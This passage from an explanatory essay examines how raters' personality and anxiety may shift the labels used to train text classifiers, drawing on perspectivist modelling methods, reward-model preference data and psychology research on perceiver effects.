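which equals the headcount only if everyone contributes the same share. Suppose 153 of the raters had given 27.5 labels each and the other 17 had given the rest. The effective number would be about 28, and the typical chance error in the pool's leaning would be 0.057 instead of 0.023.

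### When assignment follows content

All of this assumes that projects assign items to raters at random, but many have good reasons not to. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes about 40,000 comparisons between chatbot answers that the chip company NVIDIA released for training reward models. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked in separate pools for general questions, science and engineering, programming, and languages other than English. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science and engineering pool, work experience as a software engineer for the programming pool, and fluency in the language for the multilingual pool. Scale AI supplied the raters for the first three pools, and the company Translated supplied the multilingual ones.

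The raters scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). In the three pools from Scale AI, most scores were near −2 or 2, meaning one answer was clearly better. In the multilingual pool, most were near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, and that the multilingual questions may be easier, so the answers differ less in quality.

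The data cannot settle this because the company and the language changed at exactly the same point. The multilingual questions came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared. An earlier dataset from the same source also has mostly hedged scores, which supports the explanation based on the questions. But the programming questions came from ShareGPT too, and their scores are strong, so the source alone cannot explain the difference.

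A model can easily recognise the language of a text. If it learns from how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, it may learn that good and bad answers differ less in Korean than in English, even if the only real difference is how two companies' raters use the scale. A model that learns only which answer raters preferred would not have this problem.

Quality checks within a pool do not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed best for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. Agreement among the remaining scores was high in every pool, from .857 to .897 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But this filter removes raters who differ from the rest of their pool, and leaves any habits the pool shares in the labels.

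Assignment can also become less random when raters choose how much to do. *Hotter and Colder* reports that fewer people completed the later tasks, and warns of possible rater bias in the tasks with fewer labels. Comparing an early task with a late one therefore partly compares everyone who started with those who stayed. Shift work would similarly link raters to particular messages if night staff labelled the messages that arrive at night.

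Projects also commonly divide the items into batches and give each batch to one set of raters. Suppose a project splits 600 tweets into six batches of 100, each with its own five raters. If the tweets are assigned to batches at random, the raters' severity remains unrelated to content. But the project has only 30 raters, so the typical chance error in their average leaning is 0.055.

If the batches follow the search term or collection day, raters' severity becomes linked to content as well, as in the earlier example where different groups of five raters produced a false difference of 0.25 points. Gruda and Hasan avoided both problems by randomising the tweets and the raters.

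### Averaging over many tweets

Gruda and Hasan argue that errors cancel out over many tweets by the same user, which is true of random errors. Their model's typical error for a single tweet was 0.52 points. If the errors were independent, the typical error of an average over *n* tweets would be 0.52 / √*n*, or 0.095 for 30 tweets and about 0.01 for the 2,348 tweets of the average user in their study.

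They support the argument with a histogram in which the errors are nearly normally distributed around 0. But neither the histogram nor their accuracy test can reveal an error that the model shares with the 604 raters. A regression with a constant term would normally have an average error of 0 over all tweets, even if its scores were too high for one subject and too low for another.

Suppose two users are equally anxious, but 80% of one user's tweets are ambiguous and 30% of the other's are. If ambiguous tweets are scored 0.10 too high, the users' averages are too high by 0.08 and 0.03. The difference of 0.05 does not shrink with more tweets, because it comes from what each user writes about.

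Averaging makes such a difference matter more, because it shrinks the other differences between users. Gruda and colleagues used the model to score tweets by 197 company leaders and 958 employees, whom they call followers, and averaged each person's scores over 30 days to measure trait anxiety. Daily scores had a standard deviation of 0.28 points, but the standard deviation of the 30-day averages was only 0.10 for leaders and 0.11 for followers. A shift of 0.10 is therefore about a third of a standard deviation in the daily scores and about a full standard deviation in the averages. The difference of 0.05 between the two invented users would be half a standard deviation in the leaders' averages, enough to move a leader from the 50th to the 69th percentile.

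The averages seem to reflect something about the users. Among leaders, they correlated at .71 with estimates of neuroticism from a separate program, IBM Watson Personality Insights. But both programs worked from people's tweets, so some of the agreement could come from the subjects people write about.

A rating shift tied to a tweet's content could also affect the study's main result, that leaders' anxiety spreads to their followers. During the pandemic, when a leader with low trait anxiety scored one point higher on one day, followers scored 0.06 points higher on the next. If a leader and a follower tweet about the same product failure on successive days, and the model overestimates anxiety in tweets about that failure, both scores rise even if no anxiety has spread. Gruda and colleagues controlled for each person's trait anxiety, earlier scores and changes over time, but not for the subject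 of the tweets. If the subject really worried both people, the same result could arise without any rater effect.

Psychogios and colleagues later found the reverse effect, from followers to leaders. They used part of the same dataset, with the same scores, so any shift in the original model would be present in both results, and the second is not an independent check on the first.

### How large the shifts might be

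Supporters of averaging can accept all of this and still argue that the surviving shifts are too small to matter. Of the two numbers the example depends on, the pool's distance from the population has some support from data, but the 0.2 points per standard deviation of anxiety is invented. If the true figure were 0.02, ambiguous tweets would gain only 0.01 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation even in the 30-day averages, and the two invented users would differ by 0.005. Gruda and Hasan's expectation of a small influence would then be correct, although neither of their two reasons would explain it. Researchers can find out whether the figure is closer to 0.2 or to 0.02 by measuring the raters' traits along with their ratings.

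## The view that rater differences are information

Supporters of the first two views disagree about how much of the rater's influence remains in the labels, but both treat it as error. Perspectivists doubt that every item has a single correct label. If a joke amuses one reader and bores another, neither is mistaken. On subjective matters such as humour, offence or the emotion a text seems to express, a rating can depend on the rater's character and still be valid.

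### The case against a single label

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) is an early statement of this view. Aroyo and Welty asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed. Raters all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but they split over one about the use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. The second sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't state it, so the split shows that the sentence is vague. Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement is "not noise but signal". In their data, the proportions of raters choosing each answer stabilized only at about 15 raters per sentence. By that standard, Gruda and Hasan's four to seven ratings per tweet are too few to show how readers divide, even if they give a reliable average.

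Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two readings cannot both be right. Plank reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention.

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two forms of perspectivism. In the weak form, a project collects several labels per item but still combines them into one, as Gruda and Hasan did. In the strong form, it keeps all the labels for training or testing. Basile and colleagues argue that majority labels let a model present the majority's opinion as objective advice. They extend the argument to medicine, citing a study in which pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides had an agreement score of only .25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But low agreement alone doesn't show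 that several answers are right, because doctors can disagree about a patient who has one particular disease.

An average can hide a minority reading. If every reader scores one tweet 2.5, while half score another tweet 1 and half score it 4, both tweets get the same label. Majority votes can also make consistent raters look inconsistent, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements*. Suppose 60% of a pool always find a certain phrase hateful and 40% never do. If three random raters label each post, about 65% of the posts with that phrase get the label "hateful" and 35% do not. Every rater has followed a fixed rule, yet the model is trained on contradictory labels for the same phrase.

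### A separate output for each rater

Davani and colleagues' solution is to predict each rater's label first and take the vote afterwards. The language model BERT turns a text into a list of numbers, *h*, which all raters share. Each rater *j* then has a separate output layer, called a head. For a yes-or-no label, it amounts to

probability that rater *j* answers yes = *S*(*w*ⱼ · *h* + *b*ⱼ)

where *S* converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant *b*ⱼ can capture the rater's severity, and the weights *w*ⱼ can capture the interaction with content. In training, each text adjusts only the heads of the people who labelled it, but every text adjusts the shared part. To label a new text, all the heads vote.

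Davani and colleagues tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had checked for hate speech. The model with separate heads predicted the raters' majority label with an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models reached only 53.5, presumably because each learned from one person's labels. The heads' predictions also differed most on posts that had divided the raters, so a website could use those differences to decide which posts a human should check.

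The results for emotions were less clear. On Reddit comments labelled by 82 raters, separate heads did better for joy and sadness but worse for anger, disgust, surprise and fear. Raters marked fear, the emotion closest to anxiety, in only 1.6% of comments on average, and some heads had no positive example of an emotion to learn from. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, separate heads did better on four of the six emotions, including fear, though the score ranges still overlapped.

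In datasets with thousands of raters, training a separate head for each person would take a lot of computation. Davani and colleagues suggested grouping similar raters to reduce it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how much they agree and models each group instead of each person. It reports that this method outperformed both majority-vote models and models of individual raters, and took less computation to train than the individual models. This is probably because a group provides more labels to learn from than any one of its members.

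### A vector for each rater

Another method gives all raters the same output layer and describes each rater by a vector, a list of numbers that the model learns in training. In *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the model adds this vector to its representation of the text, multiplied by

weight = (*A* × text vector) · (*B* × rater vector)

The model also learns the tables of numbers *A* and *B*. Because the weight depends on both the text and the rater, a rater can affect the prediction strongly for one text and hardly at all for another. Deng and colleagues also tried a second vector, which averages the learned vectors for the labels the rater gave to other texts. It reflects the rater's general habits, such as often choosing "very negative".

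They tested the method on eight datasets. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a BERT model that used only the first kind of vector, on the five datasets with more than 50 raters. "Known" raters had also labelled training texts. For the test with "new" raters, the data were split so that no rater had labelled both training and test texts.

| Task | Labels per rater | Known raters, text only | Known raters, with vector | New raters, text only | New raters, with vector |
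|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 60 | 75.1 | 75.7 | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| Emotion | 2,361 | 63.0 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Funnier of two texts | 133 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| What a sentence implies | 24 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| Sentiment | 41 | 47.1 | 60.2 | 43.9 | 40.8 |

For known raters, the vectors helped most with sentiment and emotion, where personal reactions plausibly matter more. They did not help with new raters, because a vector can't contain information about someone who contributed no training labels. About 40 labels per person were enough for a large gain on sentiment, but Gruda and Hasan's raters gave only about five each.

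Newer work also tries to predict individual raters' labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted the share of raters who chose each label and, in a separate task, the label that a particular rater gave. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, one team (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that large language models could predict individual raters' labels effectively from examples in the prompt, without additional training for each rater.

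### Choosing a jury

Predicting every rater separately still leaves open whose prediction to use. Most classifiers settle this by default, in favour of whoever was most numerous in the data. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the user decide:

1. A model learns to predict each rater's score from the text, a vector for the rater and vectors for the groups the rater belongs to, much as a film service predicts what a customer will like.
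2. The user fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by specifying characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation.
3. For a new text, the program picks random raters who fit the seats, predicts their scores and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the tests, and takes the median of the averages. This limits the effect of a few badly predicted raters.

The same procedure could correct for a pool that is more anxious than the public. Suppose half the raters are anxious and would give a tweet 3.0, and the other half would give it 2.4. The ordinary average is 2.7. If only a quarter of the public is that anxious, a user can give anxious raters three of the twelve seats, and the score falls to 2.55. But the project would have to record its raters' trait anxiety.

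Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 online comments that 17,280 people had scored for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment and at least 20 per person. A standard model, which predicts one score per comment, was off by 0.90 points on average when predicting individual raters' scores. A version of the jury model given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, and the full version by 0.61. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals rather than their groups. This is relevant to personality because it differs widely among people of the same gender or race.

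They then asked online moderators to design juries. In the sixteen usable juries, the share of non-white raters was 2.9 times that in the original data. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Raters were more divided on the comments whose label changed, with pairs disagreeing 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest. But Gordon and colleagues compared the juries with the standard model, not with a jury that matched the original pool, so some of the changes may be due to the different model rather than the makeup of the juries.

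Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user could also exclude a relevant group or fill the jury with racists. The method shows which kinds of raters were chosen but doesn't ensure that the choice is fair.

### Minority readings are harder to predict

Perspectivists want to preserve readings that a majority would outvote, so their models should work for people who read differently from the majority. Gordon and colleagues' results are encouraging for demographic groups. Their jury model reduced the standard model's average error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters.

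The evidence is less favourable for raters with unusual views. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of perspectivist model on a large collection of datasets with ordered scales, such as ratings from 1 to 5. The models generally did better for raters who tended to agree with others. Raters who had given more labels were not significantly easier to predict, so collecting more labels from unusual raters may not be enough to predict them well.

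Some of the unusual raters may have been careless, which would also make them hard to predict. Aroyo and Welty welcome disagreement, but they mark a rater as low quality if that rater consistently disagrees with the crowd and with every other individual. A sincere rater with a rare reading fails this test if no one else shares it, but can pass if even one other rater does. Plank lists separating error from real differences as an open problem, as do Basile and colleagues.

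Other minority readings never reach the data because raters withhold them, and no model can recover them. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that poorly paid raters often give the answers they think the client wants, to avoid losing money.

### Lasting outlooks and passing moods

Perspectivism fits trait anxiety better than state anxiety. Someone who has worried for years may always read the tweet "Just not feeling work today" as a sign of distress, and a model that predicts this is predicting how a real person reads. But if someone gives the tweet a high score because they slept badly, and a lower one the next day, the first score is a poor guide even to how that person usually reads it.

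Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Kanclerz and colleagues, in *Capturing Human Perspectives in NLP*, had 40 people rate 1,000 Polish internet comments on 26 questions and showed some comments twice. The three raters they examined in detail often changed their scores, though usually not by much. When the repeat came on a different day, they changed their scores more often and tended to find the comment less negative. Repeats rated one point more negative had more often followed a run of more negative comments. But the sequence of comments had no clear effect on changes overall, and three people are too few to show how common these patterns are.

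Repeating the ratings on another day can help distinguish a rater's lasting outlook from a mood. A vector learned from a single sitting would represent a bad mood as if it were a lasting trait.

### How anxious an author seems, and how anxious the author is

Whether a rater effect counts as information also depends on what the model is meant to predict. If the target is how anxious a tweet seems to readers, differences between readers are part of what the model should predict. But when raters are guessing how anxious the tweet's author is, their own character matters only because it can make those guesses more or less accurate.

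Rater A scored the invented tweet about a performance review 3.5, and Rater B scored it 2.5. Both ratings are correct as records of how the tweet seems to each rater, and for that purpose a model that predicts both is better than one that predicts only their average of 3.0. But if the tweet's author had filled in the same questionnaire at the time and scored 2.0, the ratings would be 1.5 and 0.5 points too high as estimates of the author's anxiety. A model that reproduced both ratings perfectly would have the same errors. More raters would not necessarily help, since the typical reader may be wrong too.

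The wording of a question can change raters' scores substantially. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues had raters score how offensive a comment was to the rater personally and, separately, how offensive it was to someone. Raters gave a zero 96% of the time on the first question, but only 68% on the second. If a project asks only whether a comment is offensive, each rater has to choose which of the two questions to answer.

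Perspectivism justifies the raters' influence on Gruda and Hasan's scores only when the scores stand for perceived anxiety. When an employer uses them to look for burnout, or a researcher uses them to measure a leader's trait anxiety, whatever the rater's character adds to the score is an error, because the score is supposed to describe the employee or the leader.

### What a model stores about its raters

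A model that predicts how a particular person will rate a text necessarily contains information about that person. Davani and colleagues warn that this threatens raters' privacy, especially when the pool is small and the subject is sensitive, as when 18 people judge hate speech. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) shows that a model can learn how each of 5,002 raters responds, and in a pool that large each rater stands out less. But the paper adds that better privacy also requires combining the individual predictions effectively, which it does not study.

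Removing raters' names may not be enough to protect their privacy. Deng and colleagues argue that their method protects raters because it needs only anonymous identifiers. Yet when they grouped the raters in the sentiment data by their learned vectors, the groups differed in their typical demographics. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues conclude that labels can also be used to estimate psychological characteristics. They base this on correlations among 40 people, not on a test with new raters, so the accuracy of such estimates is uncertain. If anxiety could be estimated accurately this way, the vectors from a project like Gruda and Hasan's would amount to health information about people who had agreed only to rate tweets.

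Jury learning increases the risk because it needs raters' personal characteristics as well as their labels. Gordon and colleagues note that an attacker might recover facts such as a rater's sexual orientation by linking the data to other records. They recommend warning raters about this and exploring differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much anyone can learn about one person from a model. The noise would probably make it harder to predict the labels of the unusual raters whom perspectivists most want to include.

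Plank, as well as Davani and colleagues, nevertheless urge projects to publish individual labels where they can do so responsibly. Plank would also include background information about the raters. Publishing only averages would protect raters better, but other researchers could not check whether the raters' personality had affected the scores.

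## How far personality and anxiety shift ratings

The example of the ambiguous tweets assumed that ratings shift by 0.2 points for each standard deviation of trait anxiety. The dispute between the first two views depends on whether the true shift is close to that. If it is much smaller, perspectivists would also gain little by recording raters' anxiety. Psychologists have long studied how people's personality affects their judgments of friends and colleagues. Research on people who label texts is newer, and little of it measures anxiety.

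### How people describe others

Some people describe nearly everyone they know as kind and calm, while others judge people more harshly. Psychologists call this tendency a perceiver effect, another term for severity. In *Perceiver Effects as Projective Tests*, Wood, Harms and Vazire (2010) compared perceiver effects with the raters' own personality in three groups of American students.

In the first study, friends came to a laboratory in groups of five and rated one another on a scale from 1 to 15. In the second, first-year students rated up to three randomly chosen people from nearby rooms in their dormitory. In the third, members of fraternities and sororities rated three fellow members chosen almost at random.

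Wood and colleagues estimated how much of a rating came from the rater by correlating the scores that the same student gave to two different people. If chance determined which neighbours a student rated, a tendency to rate both as nervous must come from the student. The correlation then equals the share of variance in single ratings that comes from raters' general tendencies, or the rater share. For "tense/nervous" in the dormitory, the rater share was .24, so nearly a quarter of the variance in how nervous a neighbour seemed depended on the rater.

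The table gives the results for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism.

| | Friends | Dormitory neighbours | Fraternity and sorority members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 165 | 364 | 311 |
| Ratings | 649 | 1,004 | 802 |
| Rater share | .16 | .28 | .23 |
| Correlation with the rater's own emotional stability | .14 | .15 | .21 |
| Correlation with the rater's agreeableness | .13 | .22 | .09 |

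In all three groups, students who described themselves as less stable also saw others as less stable. The correlations look small because each compares a trait with a single rating, which also depends on the person rated and on chance. The correlation with a rater's general tendency is larger:

correlation with general tendency = correlation with single rating / √(rater share)

For the rater's own emotional stability, this gives .35, .28 and .44.

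The rater share was probably lowest among the friends because they could not give two people the same number on a question, so even the most generous student had to give some people low numbers. Comparing items in pairs removes the effect of a rater's severity in a similar way.

Among the dormitory students, a rater's agreeableness also predicted ratings of others' stability better than the rater's own stability did. Wood and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency to see others positively. Students who found others trustworthy also tended to find them interesting, happy and calm. An agreeable rater might therefore see less anxiety in a tweet because they see fewer bad qualities in people.

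Rau, Carlson and colleagues, in *What is the structure of perceiver effects?*, tested this idea on more than 100,000 judgments by 2,199 people from ten studies. They found a general positivity and more specific tendencies to see others as high or low on particular traits. The specific tendencies mattered more when a trait was easy to observe and not strongly good or bad, when raters were less personally involved, and when they had seen more of the people they judged. People who rate tweets don't know the writer, which favours a specific tendency to see anxiety, but they see only one short text, which favours general positivity.

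A habit of choosing high numbers could produce some of these correlations, since the students rated both themselves and others. But that habit can't explain why, in the third study, students whom fellow members judged to be emotionally stable also rated others more positively (r = .15). Pleasant people may also bring out pleasant behaviour and then report it accurately. Raters can't influence a tweet in this way, because the text is the same for every rater.

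### Managers and colleagues

Diaz, in *Personality and rater bias*, cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Harari, Rudolph and Laginess in which raters' Big Five traits accounted for 6% to 22% of the variance in job performance ratings. The square roots of these shares give correlations of .24 and .47, so a manager one standard deviation above average on the combination of traits that best predicts generosity would give ratings about a quarter to a half of a standard deviation higher than average.

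According to Lab Manager's *Supervisors' Personality Traits Can Have an Outsized Influence on Job Performance Appraisal* (2014), a news report on the meta-analysis, managers' agreeableness influenced their ratings the most. Extraverted managers also gave higher ratings, and managers with low emotional stability gave the lowest. Conscientiousness and openness had no effect. Personality mattered much less when managers had to justify their ratings, which may help explain the wide range, from 6% to 22%.

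A correlation between managers' traits and the ratings they give does not prove bias, because agreeable managers may have teams that work better. In *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings*, Cheng, Hui and Cascio (2017) tried to separate bias from real differences in performance by comparing ratings with a measure that relied less on any single rater. They studied 72 estate agents in Hong Kong and found that extraverted and agreeable agents rated their colleagues more generously. However, the agents chose colleagues they trusted to rate them, so raters were not randomly assigned.

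Cheng and colleagues also found that less neurotic agents rated themselves more generously. They had not predicted any link between neuroticism and ratings of others. The self-rating finding fits Gruda and Hasan's reason for preferring observers to self-reports, but it does not show that observers' own anxiety has no effect on their ratings.

The effects may also depend on what the ratings are for. Marmet (2015), in *The Impact of Rater Personality and Purpose of Appraisal on Performance Ratings*, found no significant overall effect of managers' personality on ratings. But the effects of four traits varied with the purpose of the appraisal, including adjustment, which is close to emotional stability.

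### People who label texts

For *P1SCO*, 543 people in the United States and the United Kingdom each read 50 social media comments, plus three repeats. They marked which of ten social meanings, such as support, conflict or trust, each comment expressed, and took a ten-question Big Five personality test. The researchers correlated each trait with how often a person used each label. All the correlations were small. For example, people high in openness marked "knowledge" slightly more often, and conscientious people marked "support" slightly more often.

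With 543 raters, a correlation must reach about .14 to be significant if the correction for multiple tests covers all five traits and twelve labels (the ten meanings, "other" and "none"). The weak associations that were significant were therefore probably not much above .14, and smaller ones could have been missed. These associations concern a person's habits over 50 comments, so they should be compared with Wood and colleagues' correlations of .28 to .44 rather than with those for single ratings. The effects in *P1SCO* are clearly weaker, but its personality test has only two questions per trait, and such a rough measure lowers any correlation. None of the ten meanings is close to anxiety.

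Comparing people's overall habits can also miss effects that appear only with certain texts. *Who and What?* looks for such effects in four datasets of harmful language. Its statistical model gives each rater and each text its own constant, then estimates how much the raters' characteristics, the wording, and combinations of the two add. In two datasets, with 262 and 1,385 raters, no measured characteristic had a clear effect by itself. But in the smaller one, older raters' scores depended more on how many hateful words a text contained.

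An earlier analysis of the smaller dataset had found effects of raters' characteristics. *Who and What?* suggests that these effects may have disappeared in its own analysis because its model includes a constant for each rater. Without that constant, a regression treats 13,036 ratings as if they came from 13,036 people. The typical chance error in a correlation is about .06 for 262 people but would be .009 for 13,036. The same applies to personality, so a study with few raters is still small even if each rater labels thousands of texts.

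In a third dataset, the researchers randomly divided the raters into two halves and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. Across the two analyses, roughly 40% of the clear effects depended on a combination of certain words and rater characteristics. The datasets contain no Big Five scores or measures of anxiety, but the result suggests that researchers should look for anxious raters' reactions to particular subjects as well as a constant shift in their ratings.

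Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, did measure personality. They asked 170 people to judge one hateful and one neutral post on 39 statements, such as "This post encourages violence", and kept 13 of the statements for their final analysis. They then divided the raters at the median of each Big Five trait and compared the halves. Their model treats each answer as

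answer = *a* + *b* × impression of the post + error

The impression is what a person's answers to related statements have in common. The test checks in turn whether the two halves have the same *b*, *a* and spread of errors. People with high and low neuroticism differed on the statements about violence and about fear of certain groups (p < .01 for both).

The differences appeared mainly at the last step. For conscientiousness and violence, for instance, the p-values for the three steps were .69, .047 and .003. A difference at the last step means that one half's answers were more scattered around their impressions than the other half's, which can happen even if both halves find the post equally violent on average. Sang and Stanton accept that the patterns do not directly show how people's beliefs about hate speech differ. The study used only two posts, so it also cannot show whether the differences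 would hold for other texts.

### When small groups seem to agree

The strongest claims about personality come from *Persona-E²* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 36 university-educated people aged 18 to 25 read the same 3,111 descriptions of events from news, social media and everyday life. For each event, they chose one of six emotions or "neutral" to describe how they themselves felt. Yang and colleagues grouped the raters by similar Big Five scores and found that raters agreed more with members of their own group than with people outside it.

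The table gives the difference in agreement, in percentage points, for two ways of dividing the raters.

| People in the group | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided into six groups | 26.0 | 20.0 | 17.7 | 14.4 | 13.9 | 8.3 | – |
| Divided into four groups | – | 20.4 | 18.2 | – | – | 8.0 | 5.9 |

In both divisions, the difference shrinks as the groups get larger. Groups of the same size have nearly the same difference, even when the groups differ in personality. This suggests that group size, more than personality, produces much of the result. If agreement means the share of a group that chose its most common emotion, three people answering at random would average 47%, because one person is already a third of the group. Yang and colleagues state that they equalised sample sizes, but the pattern remains. Randomly chosen groups of the same sizes would show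 how much agreement to expect if personality had no effect.

They also report a correlation of .86 between a group's average openness and how often the group responded neutrally to emotional events. The p-value of .027 is consistent with a correlation calculated from six group averages. With only six points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .16 to .98.

One group, high in both agreeableness and neuroticism, most often reacted negatively to neutral news, as one would expect of anxious readers, but it had only four people. The choice of events would also tend to exaggerate personality effects, because Yang and colleagues had a language model score candidate texts and gave the most weight to how differently people with different personalities were likely to react. Readers would probably differ less in their reactions to a random collection of tweets.

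### Anxiety and ambiguous texts

Neuroticism includes more than anxiety, and the evidence for anxiety alone is weaker. In Wood and colleagues' dormitory study, students who called themselves unstable rated others less positively overall (r = −.26), as did those who called themselves sad (r = −.17). For students who called themselves tense or nervous, the correlation was only −.06 and not significant. The study could have missed a small effect, since the weakest correlations that Wood and colleagues treat as significant in it are about .11. The positivity score also combines 20 descriptions, so we can't tell from it whether nervous students specifically saw more nervousness in others.

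The results for depression are a little clearer. Students with more symptoms rated their friends as less emotionally stable (r = −.12) in the first study and rated others less positively overall (r = −.18) in the third. General distress may therefore affect ratings more than nervousness does.

There is still a good reason to expect an effect of anxiety on ambiguous tweets. Psychologists call the tendency to settle on a threatening reading interpretation bias. They test it with material that has both a harmless and a threatening reading, such as an ambiguous sentence or a face between calm and angry, and compare how often anxious and calm people choose the threatening one. If such a bias carries over to ratings,

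shift in the average score = increase in the chance of the threatening reading × difference in score between the readings

Suppose raters give "Just not feeling work today" a 1.8 if they read it as boredom and a 3.0 if they read it as distress. If raters one standard deviation higher in trait anxiety are 10 percentage points more likely to read it as distress, their average score will be 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12 points higher. Their scores for "I feel so anxious at work" would hardly differ, because it has only one plausible reading. This difference between items would make the effect a rater-by-item interaction rather than a general difference in severity.

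However, a rater can find a situation threatening without thinking that someone else is anxious about it. A rater who dreads performance reviews may assume that the writer does too, or may admire how calmly the writer mentions one. Interpretation bias predicts the first reaction only if raters project their own feelings onto the writer. Gruda and Hasan asked raters about the writer's feelings, so evidence about readers' own reactions, like that in *Persona-E²*, applies to their task only indirectly.

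### Lasting anxiety and passing moods

A rater's anxiety on a given day is the person's usual level plus that day's deviation from it. The two can affect ratings by different amounts:

shift = *t* × usual level + *s* × deviation on the day

When hundreds of people rate at different times, their deviations from their usual anxiety mostly cancel out, unless alarming news worries most of them on the same day. The pool's usual level of anxiety doesn't cancel out, so *t* matters more for what a model can learn.

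Wood and colleagues' third study gives some idea of how lasting a rater's tendencies are. A year later, 158 of the students rated members of their organisation again, and the analysis left out repeat ratings of the same person. The rater variance in positivity was 0.0867 in the first year and 0.0849 in the second, with a covariance of 0.0594. The correlation between the two years' tendencies is therefore

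0.0594 / √(0.0867 × 0.0849) = .69

If each tendency is the sum of a lasting part and a temporary part, the lasting part accounts for 69% of its variance. Mood probably accounts for less than the remaining 31%, which also includes real changes in the students and their circumstances. Some of the lasting part may reflect students' feelings about their organisation, since those who were more satisfied with it rated its members more positively (r = .31).

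Earlier studies had found correlations of about .50 after a week and .20 after a year among schoolchildren. Wood and colleagues think these were lower than their own .69 because each rater had judged only a few people and the earlier calculations did not correct for this. The .69 is an estimate of what the correlation would be if everyone had rated many people.

These figures concern judgments of acquaintances. The earlier Polish study of repeated comments is closer to labelling, but it examined only three raters in detail. *Who and What?* lists mood and short distractions among characteristics that researchers may be unable to measure reliably. Yang and colleagues spread their work over several weeks, watched for fatigue and had abnormal labels redone. These steps should improve the labels, but they also remove some evidence of fatigue's effects.

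Fatigue can create a shared error if most raters see the texts in the same order and become harsher as they work. Gruda and Hasan's raters answered only about 30 questions each, so fatigue was probably a minor problem.

### Why tweets may differ from job ratings

An agreeable manager may know that an employee's work is poor and still give a good rating. Harari suggests that such managers want a positive outcome. Cheng and colleagues give similar examples: Uber passengers report rating drivers highly because drivers with low averages risk losing their accounts, and students rated their peers more favourably after researchers prompted them to think about group harmony. People who rate strangers' tweets for a study have little reason to be kind, so agreeableness should affect their ratings less.

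Instructions can also reduce the influence of personality, but they probably can't remove it. Sang and Stanton cite an experiment in which people who read Twitter's definition of hateful conduct partly adjusted their opinions to match it. Agreement among them was still low, at .29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rating how calm or tense a writer seems leaves even more to the rater's judgment than applying a definition does.

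A manager may have watched an employee for months, while someone rating a tweet has only a sentence or two and must guess the rest. Job ratings may therefore understate how much raters read into an unclear text, though they are likely to overstate the effect of raters' motives on tweet ratings.

### A plausible size for the shift

The shift in points for each standard deviation of anxiety is

correlation between anxiety and severity × standard deviation of severity

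Gruda and Hasan's results allow a rough estimate of the second number. Their model's typical error was 0.52 points and its R² was .49, so the averaged labels had a standard deviation of about 0.73. If their ICC of .69 is for single ratings, a single rating had a standard deviation of about 0.84, and severity can account for at most 31% of its variance. The table gives the shift in points for several possible shares of variance and correlations.

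| Severity's share of the variance | Correlation of .10 | Correlation of .30 | Correlation of .44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 31% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

A constant shift of 0.2 points would require a correlation as large as the largest in Wood and colleagues' studies, and would leave no variance for interaction or momentary error. A correlation between .10 and .30 seems more likely, because the associations were weak in *P1SCO* and stronger among acquaintances. If severity accounts for 5% to 20% of the variance, such a correlation gives a shift of 0.02 to 0.11 points. The shift could also be close to zero, given the weak result for nervous students. If the ICC is for averaged rather than single ratings, the same shares of variance give shifts about 30% larger.

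If raters were half a standard deviation more anxious than the population, as in the earlier example, scores would be 0.01 to 0.06 points too high. That is small compared with the standard deviation of users' daily scores, which is 0.28.

The effect is more concerning if it falls entirely on ambiguous tweets. If half of all tweets are ambiguous, their ratings must shift by twice the average, or 0.02 to 0.11 points. The two equally anxious users from the earlier example would then differ by 0.01 to 0.06 points. The upper figure is about half a standard deviation of the company leaders' 30-day averages. Gruda and Hasan's expectation of a small influence is therefore reasonable for single tweets, but less so for comparing the long-term averages of people who write about different subjects.

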